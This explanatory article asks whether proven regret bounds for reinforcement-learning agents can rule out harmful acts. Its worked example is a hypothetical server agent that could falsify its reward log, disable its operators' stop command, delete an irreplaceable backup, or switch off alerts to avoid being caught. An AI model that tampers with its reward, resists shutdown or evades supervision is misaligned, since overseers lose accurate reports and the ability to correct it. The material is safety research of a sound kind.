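# When a Proven Performance Guarantee Can Rule Out Dangerous Agent Behavior

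## What a performance guarantee says about an agent

A performance guarantee is a mathematical proof that a learning algorithm will score close to some standard, usually the best score any algorithm could reach. Theorists mostly prove such results to show that an algorithm learns quickly, but some AI safety researchers hope to use them to rule out dangerous behavior. If an agent would lose points by falsifying its own score, resisting shutdown, or destroying something irreplaceable, then a proof that it loses few points also proves that it rarely does these things. Nobody has to inspect the agent's inner workings. How far this inference goes depends on the details of the theorem, which take a few definitions to understand.

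### Agent, environment, reward

The theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step, an agent picks an action, the environment (everything the agent acts on) changes in response, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers can restart a machine, install an update, reroute traffic or do nothing at each step, and it receives a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how well the servers run.

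An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the obstacles to using reinforcement learning on people, separates the policy from the learning algorithm, which revises the policy as data come in. Performance guarantees usually concern the learning algorithm, specifically the number of mistakes it makes while it is still learning.

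A policy's value is its expected total reward from a given starting point. This total can be infinite when a task has no fixed end, so theorists often discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1 for each step of delay. One can read γ as the probability that the task continues for another step, which gives the agent an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. That is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The choice of γ matters for safety because, with γ = 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.00004 and so has almost no effect on a guarantee about discounted reward.

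### Regret

Regret is how much less the agent can expect to score than a stated comparison policy. Over T steps, Gazi and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{L}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step t, $\pi^*$ is the comparison policy, $\mathcal{L}$ is the learning algorithm and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. If the best policy would average 9,500 points over 10,000 steps and the agent averages 9,300, the regret is 200. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this figure under stated assumptions. The two averages describe two separate runs, each from the beginning. If the agent ruins the servers at step 5, the comparison policy still collects its points in a world where the servers work.

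The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. The player chooses one machine ("arm") per round, and no pull affects the odds later on. Regret then has a form that one can compute by hand, which *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) gives as

$$\sum_k(\mu^*-\mu_k)\,T_k$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best machine, $\mu_k$ is the average payout of machine k, and $T_k$ is the number of times the player has pulled machine k. The total is each machine's loss per pull times its number of pulls, summed over all machines.

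Suppose two machines pay 0.6 and 0.5 points on average. A player who keeps trying the worse machine in one round out of ten loses an average of 0.01 points per round. The loss is 100 points after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 points after a million, so regret grows in proportion to time. If the player's pulls of the worse machine instead grow only as the square root of the number of rounds, the loss is 10 points after 10,000 rounds and 100 after a million. Total regret still rises, but the average loss per round drops from 0.001 to 0.0001 and continues to fall toward zero. Theorists call this sublinear regret, and it is what they usually mean when they say an algorithm learns.

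One well-known way to achieve this is to be optimistic about options that have rarely been tried. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an algorithm that adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far and plays the machine with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as a machine is pulled more often, but in common versions it also grows slowly over time, so a neglected machine eventually gets another try. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, show that an algorithm must pull each machine infinitely often to have sublinear expected regret on every two-machine problem with win-or-lose payouts. This is harmless with slot machines, but it would do great harm if one of the "machines" were an action that nobody can undo. Most regret theorems assume that the environment contains no such trap.

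### Five things to read off a bound

Two theorems can both guarantee "low regret" and rule out quite different behavior. The behavior each one rules out depends on the reward it counts, the policy it compares the agent with, the class of environments it covers, the time scale, and whether it holds on average or with high probability.

The R in a formula can stand for any of three rewards. The intended reward is the score the designers want the agent to earn, which here is the real condition of the servers. The observed reward is the signal the agent receives, which can be wrong. A proxy reward is a function that designers may use as an imperfect substitute for what they want. Vanessa Kosoy (2023) points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that standard theory makes an agent's goal a function of its direct observations, whereas people can easily want something they don't directly observe,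 such as fewer people suffering from malaria. A bound on observed reward applies to intended reward only to the extent that the signal is accurate.

The comparison policy in Murphy's definition is the best policy within a specified class, chosen with full access to the true environment, so the choice uses information the agent doesn't have at the start. A narrow class can still set a low standard: if every policy in it ignores security alerts, an agent can ignore them too and have zero regret. More generally, a regret bound cannot rule out anything that the comparison policy itself does. In a changing world there may be no single best policy, so theorists compare the agent with the best policy at each moment and call the resulting measure dynamic regret. To prove anything about dynamic regret, they have to assume a limit on how often and how much the world changes.

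The class of environments is the set of possible worlds that the theorem covers. A worst-case bound holds in every one of them, while a Bayesian bound holds on average over a prior, which weights the worlds by how plausible they seem beforehand. The average can hide a large loss in an unlikely world. If a world has a weight of 1 percent, the agent can lose half of all available points there and raise its average loss by only 0.5 percent of the available points. Kosoy wants a guarantee for each environment separately, arguing that we only ever observe one universe and that good performance across an ensemble does not explain why an agent should do well in ours. The bound guarantees nothing outside the class. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its research agenda on learning theory (UK AISI's *Learning Theory*) that a model can do well on its training objective and still act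 unsafely in a different setting.

When an impressive formula turns out to be weak, the reason is most often its time scale. Murphy gives the best achievable worst-case regret for a standard class of problems as roughly √(HSAT), where the task comes in episodes of H steps, with S possible states, A actions and T steps in all. With H = 10, S = 100 and A = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is 100√T. After 10,000 steps, it permits a loss of 10,000 points. If the agent can earn at most 1 point a step, that is the most it could have earned, so the theorem has not yet ruled anything out. The permitted loss falls to an average of 0.1 points a step after a million steps, and 0.01 after a hundred million. A bound that holds only "in the limit" is weaker still, because it may not specify how many steps it takes for the loss to become small. Gazi and colleagues warn that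 algorithms with regret guarantees can perform very poorly early on, which matters in healthcare, where early decisions affect patients.

In episodic problems, the environment resets at the end of each episode, so damage does not carry over. For an agent that never restarts, *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measures regret against the best achievable long-run average reward multiplied by the number of steps. In discounted problems, regret is usually rescaled. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total can be at most 1/(1−γ), so multiplying regret by (1−γ) puts it between 0 and 1, where 1 is the whole range of possible scores. Bounds on this normalized regret can be compared across horizons. In a typical theorem from Kosoy's programme, normalized regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, that is, as the agent plans over longer horizons.

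A bound on expected regret limits the average over many runs. An average regret of 100 points over a million steps could mean that every run loses 100 points, or that one run in a thousand loses 100,000 and the others lose nothing. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that the best-tuned algorithms produce something closer to the second pattern. When a designer pushes expected regret to its theoretical minimum, the distribution of regret necessarily has a very heavy tail. The most likely cause of a very large loss is that the best machine pays badly on its first few pulls and the algorithm gives up on it. Researchers are still studying these tails, and *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) contains the first upper bounds on them that do not assume a particular parametric family of payouts.

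Under a high-probability bound, regret exceeds a set limit with probability at most δ. The bound does not restrict what happens in the runs that exceed the limit. Dann and colleagues show that an algorithm can satisfy such a bound while its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

Dann and colleagues also raise a more basic objection: regret is a sum, so a few severe mistakes can produce the same total as many slight ones. In drug treatment, for example, rare grave complications and frequent minor side effects can add up to the same regret. Even an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst available treatment, provided those cases become rare enough. An older type of guarantee, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), instead limits how many times the agent can fall short by more than ε, with high probability. But it allows the agent to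 fall short by half of ε every time. Dann and colleagues propose a stricter version that holds for every value of ε at once, and they construct an algorithm that meets it.

The buyer of a system cannot check any type of bound by watching the system run. Calculating true regret requires the best policy's score, which Gazi and colleagues note is unknown in practice. The assurance therefore has to come from the proof and its assumptions.

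### From competence to safety

In 2018 Kosoy set out a research programme to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in the hope of using it to solve the alignment problem. Kosoy argues that if the reward in a regret bound is "aligned", meaning that it measures what people really want, then the performance guarantee is to some extent also a guarantee of alignment.

At full strength the argument runs like this. Choose an intended reward under which every disaster is expensive. Prove that the agent's regret in that reward is small. Any conduct that costs a lot of intended reward must then be rare, since frequent disasters would contradict the theorem. It makes no difference whether the agent would have caused the disaster out of ignorance, through a bad plan, or in pursuit of some goal of its own, and the designers need not have thought of the failure in advance. Steven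 Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, spells out the version for shutdown. Will the algorithm seize control of its off switch? No, because that would produce a bad score, and the bound excludes bad scores. (Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy, and doubts that anyone could prove such a bound for a highly capable system without confronting the hard problems directly.)

The word "aligned" would assume the answer if the agent had to be given exactly the right reward, because nobody can write that reward down or measure it reliably. Kosoy replies that the reward in the theorem need not be a signal in the machine. The mathematician uses the intended reward to score the agent, while the algorithm may have no direct access to it. Kosoy had already constructed schemes of this type, in which the agent can hand decisions to a mentor, a trusted person whose choices it learns from.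 In one of them, the agent has to infer the goal from the mentor's behavior. A regret bound for such an agent is a substantial result because it means that the available evidence is enough to learn what people want, and that the agent acts accordingly. But that scheme relies on strong assumptions, including that the mentor's most likely action at every step is the best one.

In 2018, Kosoy gave two reasons for insisting on proof rather than relying on tests. There may be only one attempt with a very powerful system, and without a theory it is hard to know whether test results will hold for larger systems or new situations. According to the 2023 update, a proof only reduces the problem to becoming confident in a model's assumptions. Similarly, a provably secure login protocol still fails to protect a user whose password is a birthday.

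### Three things the server agent could do

The server agent is the test case for all of this. Its intended reward at each step is the share of user requests that the servers answer correctly. Its observed reward is that share as recorded in a monitoring log. The agent has broad permissions, as maintenance software tends to, and it can take three actions that its owners would not want.

The agent could edit the log so that the figure reads 1 whatever the servers are doing. This is an example of reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task.

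An agent could block its operators' stop command, for instance by disabling the program that receives it. This is an example of shutdown resistance, which covers any act by which an agent prevents, delays or disables its own shutdown.

The agent could also delete the only backup of the company's data. This frees disk space and may look like routine maintenance, and the servers keep answering requests. If the main database fails a month later, no later action can bring the data back. The deletion is an example of an irreversible mistake, or a step into a trap.

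## How a regret bound limits the chance of a harmful act

Regret registers a harmful act only through the points that the act loses, so the calculation starts with the cost of the act. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected score that any policy can reach from state s, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best it can still reach after taking action a there. The difference

$$\Delta(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$$

is the action gap, the score an agent loses by taking a once and acting optimally ever after. An optimal action has a gap of zero and every other action has a positive gap. If the server agent could have earned 80 more points, and can earn at most 30 after a botched command, the command has a gap of 50.

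### Regret as a sum of action gaps

An agent's regret is the expected discounted sum of the gaps of everything it does:

$$\mathrm{Reg}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Delta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version of this identity, now called the performance difference lemma. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected reward at step t plus γ times the expected value of $V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the gap at step t is on average $V^*(s_t)-R_t-\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$. When we multiply each gap by $\gamma^t$ and add the results, the $\gamma V^*(s_1)$ subtracted at step 0 cancels the $\gamma V^*(s_1)$ added at step 1, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves $V^*(s_0)$ minus the agent's discounted rewards, which is the regret. The proof uses only the actions the agent takes, so it also covers an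 agent that changes its policy as it learns.

The average is over the states that the agent itself reaches. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) make this explicit for their version in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*. If the agent ruins the servers at step 5, the whole loss is attributed to that act, and its later acts are compared with the best that anyone could do with ruined servers.

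Since no gap is negative, an agent cannot make up for a harmful act by doing well afterwards. Some bounds on safety constraints do allow this, because cautious steps cancel out violations. The gaps are never negative here because the comparison policy is the best one. Kakade and Langford's general lemma applies to any two policies, so a gap can be negative when the agent improves on the comparison policy. An agent measured against a mediocre policy could therefore destroy something valuable, make up the loss elsewhere and finish with zero regret.

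Now take a set of harmful acts whose gaps are all at least Δ, and let p be the chance that the agent commits one of them by step n. Every run in which it does so adds at least $\gamma^n\Delta$ to the sum, and nothing else can bring the sum down. So regret is at least $p\,\gamma^n\Delta$, which gives

$$p\le\frac{\mathrm{Reg}}{\gamma^{n}\Delta}$$

Suppose γ is 0.99, so the scores range over 100 points. A normalized regret of 0.02 is 2 points, and a normalized gap of 0.5 is 50 points. The chance that the agent commits the act on its first step is then at most 2/50, or 4 percent. The true chance is lower if the agent also loses points on ordinary mistakes, because those losses count toward the same 2 points.

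If an act has a gap of zero, an agent can commit it at every step without incurring any regret, so no regret bound can rule it out.

### Severe damage with a small gap

The gap can be small even when the damage is severe, as with the server agent's backup. Suppose the main database has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, a failure without a backup ends the service for good, and the agent has no permission to make a new backup. With γ = 0.99, deleting the backup has a normalized gap of only about 0.01, because the failure will probably come after discounting has made later rewards almost worthless. A normalized regret bound of 0.02 then doesn't limit the chance of deletion at all. With γ = 0.999, the gap rises to about 0.09, and the same bound limits the chance of an immediate deletion to 22 percent.

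If the agent could make a new backup on the next step, the gap for deleting the old one would be close to zero, because the definition assumes the best possible recovery. A real agent might delete the backup and never replace it, losing the same points in tiny amounts over thousands of steps. Regret still includes the total loss, but no single act has a gap large enough for the inequality to rule it out.

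Gradual harms pose a similar problem when an agent makes decisions very often. Blanchet and colleagues study systems that change continuously, where each action lasts for one short interval. The gap of a single action shrinks in proportion to the interval, so an agent that decides every second has gaps about sixty times smaller than one that decides every minute. For a gradual harm, such as letting a machine overheat, one has to estimate how much value the whole sequence of actions loses. Deleting a backup takes effect at once, so its gap does not shrink with the interval.

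### Long runs

Many theorems bound total regret without discounting. The expected number of harmful acts is then at most the total regret divided by the gap. If regret can grow as the square root of the number of steps, an agent can lose 1,000 points in a million steps, enough for 1,000 harmful acts with a gap of 1 point each. Over longer runs, the bound allows fewer harmful acts per step but more in total.

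A regret bound that grows more slowly with the number of episodes can permit far fewer harmful acts. For their class of systems, Blanchet and colleagues prove a bound that grows only as the logarithm of the number of episodes. If the constant in front of the logarithm were 10, the bound would permit about 140 acts of gap 1 in a million episodes. But the constant in their bound grows exponentially with the duration of an episode, and they give an example showing that no guarantee for the whole class can avoid this.

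Undiscounted bounds limit permanent damage most tightly early in the run. If the best policy earns about 1 point a step, an act that stops all reward at the first step of a million loses about a million points, so a regret of 1,000 limits its chance to 0.1 percent. The same act in the last 1,000 steps loses less than 1,000 points, so the bound would hold even if the agent were certain to take it. If the theorem holds for every run length T at once, a reader can avoid this end effect by choosing a later T. Over two million steps the permitted regret is about 1,414 points, while stopping all reward at step one million loses a million, so the chance is again limited to about 0.1 percent. Such a bound is much harder to prove when permanent damage is possible.

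### Harms late in a discounted run

With γ = 0.99, an act at step 500 has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. The limit of 4 percent for an act on the first step therefore rises to about 600 percent for an act by step 500. The limit exceeds 100 percent from step 321 onward, so the bound no longer excludes anything. To keep the limit at 4 percent up to step 500, the theorem would have to guarantee a normalized regret of about 0.00013 instead of 0.02.

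A longer horizon makes permanent harms easier to exclude. With γ = 0.999, the weight at step 500 is 0.61, so if the normalized regret is 0.02, the probability of an act at that step with a normalized gap of 0.5 is at most 6.6 percent. An act that destroys half of all future reward has a gap of 0.5 at any discount, but the gap of a temporary harm shrinks as γ rises. An act that takes the servers down for ten steps has a gap of about 0.1 with γ = 0.99 and 0.01 with γ = 0.999. Raising γ therefore makes temporary harms harder to exclude unless the regret bound falls as fast as the gap.

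The discount would matter less if a theorem also limited the loss from step 500 onward, with discounting restarted at that step. A bound measured only from the start does not limit this loss, since an agent can behave very badly 500 steps in and still have low regret measured from the start.

### Rare runs with very large losses

Expected regret is an average over runs, so a normalized regret of 0.02 permits an agent to lose everything in 2 percent of them. No act can cost more than the whole range of scores. The limit on any act's chance can therefore never fall below the normalized regret itself, however terrible the act is. (Some theorists multiply the rewards of the steps instead of adding them, so that a single zero wipes out the score.)

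Fan and Glynn also calculate how heavy the tail of regret is for the best-tuned bandit algorithms. The expected regret of these algorithms grows as log T, the slowest rate possible, so the chance of a loss proportional to T is at most of order (log T)/T. The actual chance is close to that limit. For many kinds of payout, the chance that regret exceeds x falls only as about 1/x, for x up to a fixed share of T. In a million rounds, the chance of losing more than 100,000 points is then very roughly 1 in 100,000. Such runs add only about one point to the average, so a bound on the average does little to rule them out.

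The chance falls so slowly because an algorithm that has stopped favoring the best machine tries it only about log T more times. About log T unlucky payouts are therefore enough to keep the mistake going for most of the run, and the probability of a streak that short shrinks only as a power of T. A bad machine would have to keep paying above its average for about T pulls to look good for that long, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in T.

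The 1/x rule holds for normally distributed payouts and most other continuous families, but win-or-lose payouts have a lighter tail. For two machines that win with chances 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula for one standard algorithm gives an exponent of log 0.4/log 0.5, or about 1.32, rather than 1. With that exponent, and ignoring constants, the chance of pulling the worse machine more than 100,000 times is about 1 in 4 million. The exponent approaches 1 as the two machines become more alike. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* adds that two much broader classes, payouts within fixed limits and payouts with a bounded moment, lack the property that produces the exact 1/x rule. This is reassuring for rewards between 0 and 1, though the tail can still be heavy.

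Designers can make the tail lighter by having the algorithm explore more. In Fan and Glynn's analysis, doubling the amount of exploration changes the tail from about 1/x to about 1/x² or lighter. This is worthwhile when a pull of the worse machine costs a little money. But if one of the "machines" is a harmful act, the agent commits that act more often in ordinary runs, in exchange for fewer runs in which it gets stuck repeating it. Fan and Glynn also find that expected regret can grow almost in proportion to T if the best machine's payouts vary more than the algorithm's design assumes.

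A high-probability bound can rule out more. If the gaps along the agent's actual path add up to less than 40 points in 99.9 percent of runs, an act with a gap of 50 cannot occur in any of those runs. The chance that a run includes such an act is therefore at most 0.1 percent.

### When the gaps vary

These calculations all assume that the smallest gap among the harmful acts is known. In medicine, the gap between two treatments varies from patient to patient, and for some it is almost zero. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a harm bound for this case, for a policy that an algorithm learns from past records.

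Li and colleagues say a treatment harms a patient if the patient's outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference treatment. The harm rate is the share of patients in the same state who are harmed. Because nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, they assume a statistical link between the two. The strength of this link cannot be estimated from the data, so they recommend trying several values. The learned policy maximizes the outcome minus a penalty β times the harm rate.

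In place of a known minimum gap they use a margin condition, which limits how often the choice is close. If Δ(x) is the gap between the best and second-best treatments in state x, the condition is

$$\Pr\big(0<\Delta(x)<t\big)<C\,t^{\alpha}$$

for every threshold t, with constants C and α. A large α means that near-ties are rare. The proof splits the policy's wrong choices at the threshold. Those with a gap below t make up at most $Ct^\alpha$ of the discounted time. Those with a larger gap each cost at least t, so by the same division as before they make up at most ρ/t, where ρ is regret multiplied by (1−γ). Li and colleagues choose t to balance the two terms and find that the policy makes a wrong choice in at most

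$$(C+1)\,\rho^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

of the discounted time. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.0001, this is 2 percent for α = 1 and 0.2 percent for α = 3. When α = 1, a tenfold cut in wrong choices takes a hundredfold cut in regret.

Li and colleagues convert a bound on wrong choices into a bound on harm by multiplying it by 2/(1−γ). This factor appears too small, because one wrong treatment can raise a patient's harm rate at every later step. The factors in the intermediate steps of their companion proof about outcomes multiply to 2/(1−γ)², apart from a constant for the size of the outcomes. With γ = 0.9, the value in their experiments, this safer factor is ten times larger. Using it doesn't change how fast the bound on harm falls as regret falls.

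The theorem limits excess harm, which is the difference between the learned policy's harm and the optimal policy's. The optimal policy can itself do a lot of harm. In an example with four patients who each receive treatment twice, surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication scores 29 and halves the harm rate. The penalty β is meant to make the optimal policy prefer the second plan. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a penalty of 7 reduced the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.065, while the estimated outcome fell from 6.063 to 5.095 (assuming no correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes). An agent with zero regret under that penalized objective would still harm some patients, but none of that harm would be excess harm.

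### The point at which a low score becomes a catastrophe

Regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this gap cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a ruinous one. An agent can fall far short of the best possible score and still leave people better off than they would be with no agent.

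They propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected score if nobody deploys the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, which is bad but hardly a catastrophe, so they need a second point to give a sense of scale. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected score of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the events are independent of people's preferences and follow the distribution with the shortest computer program. A score V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

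$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

Marklund and colleagues use the video game Minecraft as their main illustration. A player may spend a very long time building a city, which would be gone if someone filled the world with random blocks or with nothing but air. The value of such a world is roughly the orthogonal value, and a fall from the baseline to it has η = 1. A worse world is possible, such as one full of giant spider-shaped buildings for a designer with a phobia of spiders, but creating it would take an agent that wanted to hurt the designer. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that destroy what people value as a by-product of pursuing some other goal.

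In a small grid world where both values can be calculated, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a score of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. Relating this to regret also requires the best possible score. If that were 9, a regret below 1.2 would guarantee that the agent is better than no agent, and a regret below 5.1 would rule out a 0.5-catastrophic score.

These reference points also show how a small normalized regret can mean a large loss. Suppose the best city scores 10, empty land scores 0 and the spider city scores −90. A normalized regret of 0.05 is then 5 points of the 100-point range, which is half the best city's score.

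The definition applies to an average that the designer takes in advance over everything the designer is uncertain about, so, like expected regret, it can miss a small chance of a disaster. A design that scores 9 in 95 percent of cases and 0 in the other 5 percent averages 8.55, which is above the baseline, so it is not catastrophic to any degree under the definition. For limiting the chance of a disaster, the threshold is more useful for choosing the gap. An act on the first step that lowers the best achievable score from 9 to 3.9 has a gap of 5.1, and a regret of 0.2 limits the chance of that act to about 4 percent.

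### Working back from a tolerable risk

Someone who has to judge a proof can run the inequality in reverse. Choose a tolerable chance p and the number of steps n over which it should hold. Estimate the normalized gap g of the act. The theorem must then guarantee a normalized regret of at most

$$p\,g\,\gamma^{n}$$

The estimate of g should err on the low side, since overestimating the gap makes the risk look smaller than it is. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are usually unknown, but a cautious estimate can be made without them by taking the score of a policy that is known to work and avoids the act, then subtracting an upper bound on what any policy could score after the act. If an ordinary maintenance script would earn 0.95 of the available score, and no policy could earn more than 0.5 after the damage, the gap is at least 0.45. The gap also depends on the state (deleting one of two backups lowers the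 achievable score only slightly), so the estimate has to hold in every state where the act would be harmful.

Suppose the servers' owners accept a 1 percent chance that the agent deletes the only backup within 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.999 and the gap of 0.09 from before. The agent's normalized regret must then be at most 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.37, or about 0.0003. This means the agent can lose only about a third of a point out of 1,000 to all its mistakes combined. It loses a whole point if one failed update takes the servers down for one step. An agent that still has to learn how the servers work is unlikely to stay within that limit.

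The owners could instead change the intended reward so that deletion lowers the score more. A large one-time penalty does not help, because it also widens the range of possible scores. On the normalized scale, a penalty that lasts for one step adds at most 1−γ to the gap, which is 0.001 here. The loss has to continue after the deletion. If the intended reward is zero at every later step, the gap rises to about 0.95 for an agent that would otherwise have earned 95 percent of the available score, and the permitted regret rises to about 3.5 points in 1,000, ten times as much as before. But under that reward the deletion is a trap by definition, and an agent that does not know this beforehand cannot safely find out by trying.

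## Whether tampering with the reward breaks the guarantee

These calculations all assume that regret is measured in intended reward. Most textbook theorems use observed reward, because it is the only reward in their models. The two kinds of bound have opposite consequences for an agent that can edit the log its reward comes from.

### The log edit under each bound

Suppose 5 percent of user requests are malformed, so perfectly maintained servers answer 95 percent of requests correctly, while neglected servers answer 20 percent correctly. An unedited log shows these rates, and an edited log shows 1 at every step. The table gives the normalized regret, with γ = 0.99, of three ways to behave from the first step onward.

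| Behavior | Regret in observed reward | Regret in intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the servers, leave the log alone | 0.05 | 0 |
| Edit the log, then neglect the servers | 0 | 0.75 |
| Edit the log, then maintain the servers | 0 | less than 0.01 |

The policy with the highest observed reward edits the log, so every run without an edit earns at least 0.05 less. If a theorem guarantees an observed regret of at most 0.02, the agent must edit the log in at least 60 percent of runs. An agent that works honestly at first and always edits later can delay the edit for at most 50 steps. A looser bound of 0.1 would permit both honest work and the edit.

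If intended regret is at most 0.02, the chance that the agent edits the log and neglects the servers from the start is at most 0.02/0.75, or 2.7 percent. The bound does not rule out the edit itself, because an agent that falsifies the log but keeps maintaining the servers loses less than one point in 100, for the step it spent on the edit. If the owners need an accurate log, perhaps to decide when to buy new machines, the intended reward must also depend on the log's accuracy.

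Supervision can make honest work the best policy even when the goal is to maximize observed reward. Suppose the owners catch an edit at once with chance c and then cut off all reward for good. The edit is worth 1−c and honest work is worth 0.95, so the best policy edits the log only if c is below 5 percent. But first disabling the owners' alerts lowers c and makes the edit worthwhile again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent with broad powers could assign itself high reward "by fiat" and would then have no reason to stop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the prospect of tampering later gives a capable reward maximizer reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now. It might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion.

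Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, measured how far observed reward can differ from intended reward. They used a grid of 25 tiles in which one tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, 100 times for a million steps each. In simple settings, Q-learning converges to the policy with the highest observed reward. It did well by observed reward, the usual measure, averaging about 0.92 points a step. Its intended reward averaged only between 0.01 and 0.03 points a step because it spent almost all its time on the false tile.

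### Why a bound on intended reward is hard to get

Everitt and colleagues model the problem by adding one ingredient to a standard reinforcement learning environment with a finite set of states. Each state s has an intended reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1 (they call it the true reward), and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

C leaves the reward unchanged where the signal is accurate, and turns every reward into 1 in a state where the agent has edited the log. The model also covers unintended errors, as when an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets. It scored about 20 percent more than a winning strategy but lost every race. Regret is calculated from $\dot R$, although the agent sees only $\hat R$.

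Without some restriction on C, no agent can do well in every world. Each world in the class has a mirror world, in which each state's intended reward is 1 minus its original value and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. The intended rewards it earns in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so an agent that averages 0.95 a step in one world averages 0.05 in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. If policies can range from 0 to 1 point a step, every agent loses at least half a point a step in some world, however long it runs, so sublinear regret is impossible.

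They call this a no-free-lunch theorem and do not find it surprising, since an unrestricted C leaves no connection between what the agent sees and what people want. The more useful question is how much C must be restricted. A natural restriction is to assume that corruption is rare, with some states certainly safe and at most q of the remaining "risky" states corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also assume an unusually easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and high rewards are plentiful.

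Even then, ordinary learners can still perform badly. Take ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward explores them all and settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. Suppose the observations are the same, but that state's true reward is 0.1 and the true reward of the state observed as 0.1 is 1. Only two states are corrupt, yet the agent then gets 0.9 less true reward at every step than it could. With n risky states the loss per step is 1−1/n, so it grows as risky states are added.

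Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can suffer the same loss even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes its best estimate of the intended reward. After seeing every state, the agent will prefer one of them, and the class contains a world with the same observations in which that state is the worst. This is a worst-case result, so a Bayesian bound for the same agent could still be low.

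### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the edited log is its only evidence about what happens after an edit, the agent receives no evidence that the log is wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore study "decoupled" learning, in which the agent can receive evidence about one state while it is in another.

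Suppose the server agent can be in three states: maintained servers with an honest log, neglected servers with an honest log, and neglected servers with an edited log. Ignoring the malformed requests, the intended rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the logged rewards are 1, 0 and 1. Even if the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, it cannot tell whether the edited state is worth 1 or 0, because the log may be accurate everywhere. If it stays in the edited state, it can lose one point of intended reward at every step.

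Now suppose the agent also gets customer reports about how well the service worked in each of the three states, and that only the edited state distorts them.

| State in which the agent reads the reports | Report on maintained | Report on neglected | Report on edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neglected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The report in the edited state gives that state's value as 1, but the reports in the other two states give it as 0. If the value were really 1, the other two reports would both be wrong and two states would be corrupt. The assumption allows only one corrupt state, so the edited state must be worth 0. The agent can work this out without knowing in advance which state is corrupt.

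The general theorem requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the number of corrupt states. In the second case, uncorrupted observations always outnumber corrupted ones. This takes at least three observing states if one state is corrupt, and five if two are. The agent can then learn the whole intended reward function in finite expected time, so an agent that maximizes its estimate of intended reward has sublinear regret. The same agent failed when it could observe only its current state.

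The finite time can be very long. Everitt and colleagues bound it by

$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. With three states, three actions and D = 1, this is 972 steps. With 100 states, ten actions and D = 5, it is 2 × 10¹⁷. Their proof uses an explorer that wanders at random, and a better one would be faster, but the theorem promises nothing sooner. The explorer also visits every state, corrupt ones included, on the assumption that it can always leave again. Other theorists treat corrupt states as traps to stay out of.

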